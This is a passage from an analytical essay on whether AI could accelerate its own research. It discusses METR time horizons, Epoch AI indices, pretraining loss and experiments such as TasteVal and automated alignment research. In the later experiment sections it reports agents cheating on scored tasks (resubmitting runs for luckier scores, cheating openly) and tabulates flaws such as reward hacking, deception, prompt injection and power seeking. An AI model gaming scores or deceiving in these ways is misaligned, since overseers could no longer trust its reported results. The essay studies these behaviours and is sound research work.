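An older argument of LeCun's has fared worse. In talks in 2023, he said that language models were bound to fail at long answers because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet Alpöge's proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and every step is valid. The formula assumes that a model never goes back to fix a mistake, so it doesn't apply to a model that can check its work and try again. The argument keeps some of its force where nothing can check the work.

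LeCun now partly accepts this. He said in Seoul that AI mostly replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). These exceptions are a problem for the view that takeoff will be slow, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A system that can't do physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, might still discover a better training method. If so, the physical world would limit what AI could do with its intelligence for a while, but it wouldn't stop AI from improving itself.

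He also argued that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and dominate humanity, because AI develops gradually in many fields. Progress has generally been gradual so far, but people did most of the research behind it, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the research.

### Learning on the job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give more weight to limits outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between new AI methods, the useful products people build with them, and widespread adoption. They expect products and adoption to take decades, as happened with electricity. For many jobs, developers learn what goes wrong only when they put a system to work, and they have to do so cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving car companies, for example, put a few cars on the road and fix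 the failures they find before adding more, a process that has taken well over a decade.

Their later work gives this some support. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability includes whether a system gets the same result each time and copes with small changes to a task. An employer who can't predict when a system will fail has to keep checking its work, which limits how much the system can speed up work.

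The argument is strong for medicine, driving and most of the economy. Chan and colleagues accept much of it, and write that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. The argument is weaker for AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own work the day the model is ready, without first persuading a customer or a regulator. It can also put up with the model's mistakes, and keep detailed records of how the model is used and where it fails.

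Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction still holds, but only just, after the statistical tie between ten bots and ten professionals in summer 2026. They expected human forecasters to be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Lawrence's argument would also suggest, so a clear lead for the bots over the next year or two would count heavily against that view.

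### Erdil's date of 2045

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who estimated *r* for chess programs, expects AI to have dramatic effects, but later than many others who expect them. In 2025 he thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work by roughly 2045. He had just co-founded Mechanize, which builds training tasks meant to help AI automate work, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play the technology down. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), he and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that such AI would cause explosive economic growth. They found most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, though they thought nobody should be highly confident of the result.

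Erdil expects a long wait mainly because of compute. He argued in 2025 that the compute used for the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten in about fifteen years and had brought only a handful of major new abilities, such as using language and reasoning through problems. He thought perhaps three or four more factors of ten were possible before AI would need an implausible share of the world's output. If each missing ability requires about as much growth in compute as the earlier ones did, that growth will slow before AI has all of them.

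His count of abilities is rather arbitrary. Someone who divided them more finely could find dozens, and would conclude that each had taken little to achieve. The count also doesn't help predict when a particular achievement will come. Yudkowsky points out that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035.

But the proof does little to weaken Erdil's argument, because he also relies on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. People evolved to see, move and pursue goals over months, and only recently took up mathematics. On this view, AI could well prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can work as a reliable office assistant.

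The stronger reason to doubt Erdil's date of 2045 is that AI might be able to do AI research before it masters all remote work. Automated researchers could then work on the missing abilities and might find ways to achieve them with far less compute. Erdil doubts this because he expects researchers and compute to be complements. If σ is near zero, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and 2045 could be a reasonable guess. If σ is near 2.58, they could get much more out of the chips they had, and 2045 would probably be far too late.

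## Measured trends in what AI systems can do

Erdil's count of a handful of major abilities in fifteen years is too coarse to show whether AI progress has recently sped up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a finer unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the resulting chart introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

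### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works in practice:

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
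2. Researchers give an AI model the tools it needs and run it six times on each task. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for any that fooled the program without doing the work.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the time horizon.

One way to write the curve is

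chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. An employer who needs 80% reliability would therefore get a time horizon only a quarter as long.

The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works on it. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

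The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks with very different success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would not help with many of its failures.

### From one hour to 27

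In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

After METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

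By May 2026, the best models succeeded on so many of these tasks that METR called any time-horizon measurement above 16 hours unreliable. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

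Something that doubles every *T* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. The last column of this table shows how long it would take to get from 27 hours to 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work) if each rate continued.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 43 months |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times | 34 months |
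| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times | 27 months |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17 times | 18 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 22 months |

All five rates come from METR, but the slowest implies a wait more than twice as long as the fastest. Comparing the one-hour reading of March 2025 with the 27-hour reading twenty months later gives a rough check of a doubling every 4.2 months, although the tasks were different.

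### Error bars and tidy tasks

In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded on nearly every task, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest.

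In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 measurement, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though the harder tasks make the comparison inexact.

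The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. This makes sense because if METR's times for people were all double the true values, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

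METR may have found stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. If it did, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the real growth would be faster than METR's figures show.

The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Part of that growth came from passing through this easier range, but growth since then did not.

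The most serious criticism of METR's tasks is that they are tidy: they come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and have answers that a program can score. METR says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who knows the project might need much less time. Its researchers found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

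Some of the November tests required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and her colleagues did find that models were improving at tasks that are hard to score. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from her workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

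Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. He compares figures from inside OpenAI with an estimate of what METR's method would have shown on 1 September 2026, both for the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes.

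The gap is less certain than this comparison suggests, because the 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from another index, not a METR measurement. Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam himself discusses. Even so, an employer who gave a model a day's ordinary work because it had a 27-hour time horizon would often be disappointed. Researchers study separately, in trials with programmers, how much faster people work with AI.

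Some AI research, such as making training code run faster, is close to METR's tidy tasks. Other parts, such as choosing what to study next, are much more like the tasks on which the models did badly. The time horizon is therefore a better guide to how soon AI could take over the engineering than to how soon it could run a research programme.

### One scale for many tests

Most AI tests stop being useful within a few years, because the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Teachers could do the same with pupils who took different exams, as long as enough pupils took more than one. If the pupils who took both the French and physics exams did worse in physics, physics was probably the harder exam, and a 60% in it should count for more than a 60% in French.

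The index has arbitrary units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two.

*Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, have raised the record by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's scores fit the faster rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record with 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in early March 2026, a gain of 14 points in just over eleven months. Progress may have sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found roughly double the earlier pace at Anthropic after October 2025.

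Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in three. A single straight line best fitted the whole period for the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, which is a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for these problems and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at work under such tight limits.

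If that explanation is right, some of the acceleration on other tests reflects which skills developers chose to train, and would be weak evidence about AI's ability in general. This weakness matters less for an intelligence explosion, because AI companies have strong reasons to train their models in programming and AI research.

### What an existing ability costs

The index measures the best that AI can do, but price also matters because it limits how many automated researchers a company can afford to run. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, which means it halves roughly every three months.

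Epoch AI gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. Scoring 75% on it cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The cost fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

Even 13-fold is far more than the yearly gain of about two and a half to three times in most of the software efficiency estimates Tadepalli used. One reason is that developers can train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one, which makes an existing ability cheaper to use but doesn't make the next one cheaper to discover. Falling prices are therefore a much better guide to how quickly an existing ability can spread than to when new abilities will arrive.

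### The steep fall in pretraining loss

Test scores depend on everything a developer does to a model. *Pretraining loss* measures only the first stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then

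loss = average of −ln(p)

over all the tokens in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on samples of its own code that it had kept out of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

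overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

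Nobody could have predicted from the numbers alone that going from 40% to 47% would bring major mathematical results. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for the next level is therefore also a guess, though the people making it have seen several earlier levels reached.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Ordinary scaling laws predict that the decline would slow instead, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the last.

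Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model's loss adds up to 91 over a passage of 100 tokens, an average of 0.91 per token. If a new method divides the same passage into 95 tokens, the average rises to 0.96 even though the model predicts the passage just as well. A change like that could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the earlier line too flat, but it came too early to explain the steep fall in 2026.

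Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, worries that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact. The blogger Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but he notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

The chart also shows that loss misses much of the progress in capability. GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, but was much more capable. Nearly all the progress in between came from reasoning and from training after the first stage. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated this effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models (range 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that this holds for the private models of the leading companies.

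### Scales without equal steps

These measures give very different answers to the question of how much AI progress has accelerated.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | 1.9 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| Pretraining loss at OpenAI | Falling 0.022 a year | Falling 0.156 a year | 7.1 |
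| WeirdML V2 | One straight line | The same line | 1 |

The two measures show acceleration at different times. The Epoch index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, but the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed until more than a year later. The first acceleration came mostly from what developers did after pretraining, and the second came from pretraining.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI ability has no scale with equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature on a cold day as on a warm one, but nobody can say whether a point on a test is the same increase in ability at 50% as at 95%. Lewis accepts that tests can usually rank models correctly, but denies that they can show how much better one model is than another, which we would need to know to say that progress is speeding up.

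Suppose models released in three successive years answer 50%, 90% and 99% of a test's questions correctly. The first gain is 40 points and the second is 9, so progress seems to have slowed. But the share of wrong answers fell fivefold, from 50% to 10%, and then tenfold, to 1%, so progress also seems to have sped up. Both descriptions are correct, and METR's series has the same ambiguity, since a steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an increasingly steep curve on a linear one.

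Lewis is right about gradual changes, because a different scale can make a gentle curve bend the other way. A sudden break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. A smooth change of scale stretches the progress just before and just after the break equally, so the ratio between them does not change. If OpenAI's data are sound, the pace of pretraining changed in early 2026 on any smooth scale of loss, but this doesn't show that progress in overall ability sped up sevenfold.

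People can also avoid the problem by choosing a scale with practical meaning. A budget can be measured in dollars, which are equal units to whoever pays, and the date when AI first does a particular job needs no scale. Christiano's suggestion of tracking the speed of AI research itself has the same advantage, as long as someone can measure that speed.

### Several causes for one line

Trends are good evidence that a certain pace is possible, because AI has already progressed at that pace. They can also be evidence against a claimed obstacle. If a shortage of text or some missing idea had already halted progress, the time horizon and the Epoch index would have levelled off, and neither has.

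A trend in AI capabilities is much weaker evidence about its cause than about how fast capabilities are improving. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within the same few months: they used more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Because of this overlap, we can't tell from the date of the acceleration how much each change contributed.

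How long the faster growth can last depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January 2026 figures, attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by shifting compute from other work, but once it uses half, it can at most double the amount without more chips. The essay therefore concluded that growth should fall back in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. Growth was still about tenfold a year in November 2026, but the slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

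On data up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like steady doubling, and METR notes that small differences in the data could put the eventual ceiling almost anywhere. The good fit therefore doesn't show how long the doubling will last.

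The time horizon has been doubling faster and faster, much as it probably would in the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. A few years of rapidly growing budgets and one good new training method could produce the same figures. If spending levelled off, progress would keep speeding up in an intelligence explosion, but would slow down if budgets and the new method were behind the trend. To distinguish the two before then, we would have to know how much AI had contributed to the research behind the trend.

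## Experiments on how well AI does AI research

Unlike trends, controlled experiments can isolate AI's contribution. In some, people and AI do the same research task under the same limits. In others, people do some of their normal work with AI and some without it, which directly measures how much AI speeds up research.

### METR's early experiments

METR's RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours, the best AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours split over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best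 agent.

A person barely has time in two hours to read the starting code and run a few tests, so some of AI's lead came from starting faster. METR learned more from the longer attempts, where AI gained much less from the extra hours than people did, a serious weakness in a researcher.

In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

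The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and programmers who already knew their code extremely well. The programmers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed is a more lasting finding. If experienced people can't tell whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, their estimates are poor evidence of a research speed-up.

METR then repeated the trial with newer tools. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among programmers who had taken part before, and 4% less among new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models speed programmers up meaningfully. It argues that the true gain was probably larger than measured, because some programmers who expected AI to speed up their work refused to take part or kept those tasks out of the study.

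Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall, but if she leaves the five tasks it helps with out of the trial, the trial finds no saving. Many programmers also now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done in a day. METR is changing the design because this kind of trial works only if people are still willing to work without AI.

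### Choosing the next experiment

Programming is only part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose the next experiment and interpret its result. The tested model may only describe experiments. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so the tested model gains no advantage from being a better programmer.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published another that they had not used. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, full of spam and cookie notices, and must pick the best 500 million for training a small model. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks under the same limits. At least two experts tried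 each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the best models at any given time doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

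The models' final scores, measured against the experts' results, grew much more slowly. They doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Both trends can be right, because extra compute usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose each doubling of compute raises an expert's score by 5 points. A model that finishes 5 points ahead could have matched the expert with half the compute, and one that finishes 10 points ahead, with a quarter. The multiplier therefore grows much faster than the quality of the result. If a company uses the saved compute on the same problem, it gains only those few extra points, though it could also use it on other problems.

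The multiplier also counts the weaker run's whole budget, even if that run stopped improving early. Suppose an expert with a 40-hour budget reaches his best score after 15 hours, while a model takes 20 hours to reach the same score and then passes it. The model gets a multiplier of 2, even though the expert reached that score sooner. Penalising a researcher who gets stuck is reasonable, but a multiplier of 2 doesn't always mean that the model was twice as fast.

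AI has become better at using long budgets, which was its main weakness in RE-Bench. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily count a lucky run as an improvement. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

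Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. The tasks reward skilful use of existing methods, so they can't show whether people or AI would be better at inventing a breakthrough like the transformer.

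Each task also comes with a program that scores the results, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the tasks with the scoring hidden, so their results might have worsened just as much.

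### Fixing ten flaws in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI more of the research to do. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one flaw in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. The agents repeated this process until the scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours.

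| Flaw | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
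| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Adds claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best method for each of the ten flaws also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the check for whether training had damaged other abilities was lenient. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten methods, and with five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the test was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops.

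For comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the flaws, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the average human idea closed 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

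The comparison favors the agents because they made about 150 attempts at each flaw and saw a score every time, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after testing. Some of the agents' lead is also luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest between people and AI.

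A fairer test compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 where the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This suggests that when agents get a score every half hour, the starting idea matters less than the search that follows. But much of the agents' thinking had already been done by people in the published literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique.

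Another test resembles the feedback loop more closely, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and in 60 hours closed 65% of the gap on the same ten flaws. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the test didn't measure any other flaws. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents beat human researchers at working out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem with a clear score.

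Agents also sometimes cheat when a task has a clear score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at Arcadia Impact in which agents sometimes cheated openly and often misunderstood the purpose of the task. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. People have to check such work, and calculations of how much time AI has saved can easily omit the time this takes.

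### Judging ideas without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell a good research proposal from a bad one before anyone has tried it. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is right if it prefers the one that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

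Someone who guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If ten models guessed, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one reached 60%. So the test gives little evidence that any model can do better than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. They caution that with so few pairs it is hard to tell which models are better.

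People's judgement was less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The figure rose to 68% for scores that they had discussed and were strongly confident in, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. A member of the team replied that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

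A more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this by comparing AI proposals, based on papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. AI matched people's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But this test also rewards resemblance to people, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would score badly.

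AI's judgement looks better on questions that results can settle. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was sometimes more accurate than experts at predicting which ideas would work. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. They compared the models with a crude method that assumes each score will equal the previous one. The best models closed about half the gap between that method's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030, which is slow by the standards of recent AI progress.

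AI is therefore strong at research in which a quick score shows whether an idea worked. Its judgement of untested ideas is weak or unknown, partly because researchers have no good way to grade it. Training probably explains some of the difference, since developers can reward a model for a correct result far more easily than for a wise choice of problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar split in everyday use, saying the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

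### What a feedback loop would need

To improve AI without human help, a system has to choose a problem, find a way to measure progress, search for a solution and notice when the measure has become misleading. The experiments mostly test the search for a solution. In the alignment study, for example, people picked the ten flaws and inspected the tests by hand before any agent started work.

AI may be able to make a lot of progress without anyone inventing a new goal, by improving scores on measures that developers have used for years, such as how well a model predicts text and how much compute it needs. Developing abilities that nobody knows how to test would be much harder.

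Jaffe and Sherburn applied their TasteVal trend to two existing models of AI progress, including the AI Futures Model by Kokotajlo and others. With Kokotajlo's own settings, better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate in 51% of that model's simulations. With the TasteVal trend, this rises to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, which the TASTE results give some reason to doubt.

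The other model is from Cunningham and colleagues' work on the economics of self-improvement. In it, software progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 0.154 on a logarithmic scale, or about 17%. They estimated the actual gain at about 0.09, without counting better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that better choices make experiments 0.151 more productive per point. The gain from more capable AI researchers is less certain, at between 0.15 and 0.3. Taking 0.25 for it, and weighting each gain by its share of research spending, gives:

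- half on experiments and half on AI researchers: ½ × 0.151 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.20
- a third each on experiments, AI researchers and people: ⅓ × 0.151 + ⅓ × 0.25 = 0.13

The loop sustains itself in the fully automated company but not in the one that still spends a third of its budget on people, even though AI is equally good at research in both. So whether people are still needed can matter more than how much better AI is than people at the tasks it has taken over.

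A large gain on a task also leads to a smaller gain in the speed of AI progress. If the TasteVal result applied everywhere, it would suggest that every experiment at a company could become 2.3 times as informative. In the formula that gives compute two-thirds of the weight, total research would then rise by a factor of 2.3^(2/3), or about 1.74. If researchers also duplicate some of each other's work, so that λ is 0.5, software would improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

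Even that assumes results from one chip carry over to experiments on thousands of chips, and that the company's own researchers are no better than the experts in the test. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but newer systems are probably approaching it. They also report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

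## Observations of AI research inside the companies

A feedback loop in AI research should show up first inside the companies that build the leading systems. These companies have records of real projects, which experiments can only imitate, but they decide what to publish.

### What the companies report

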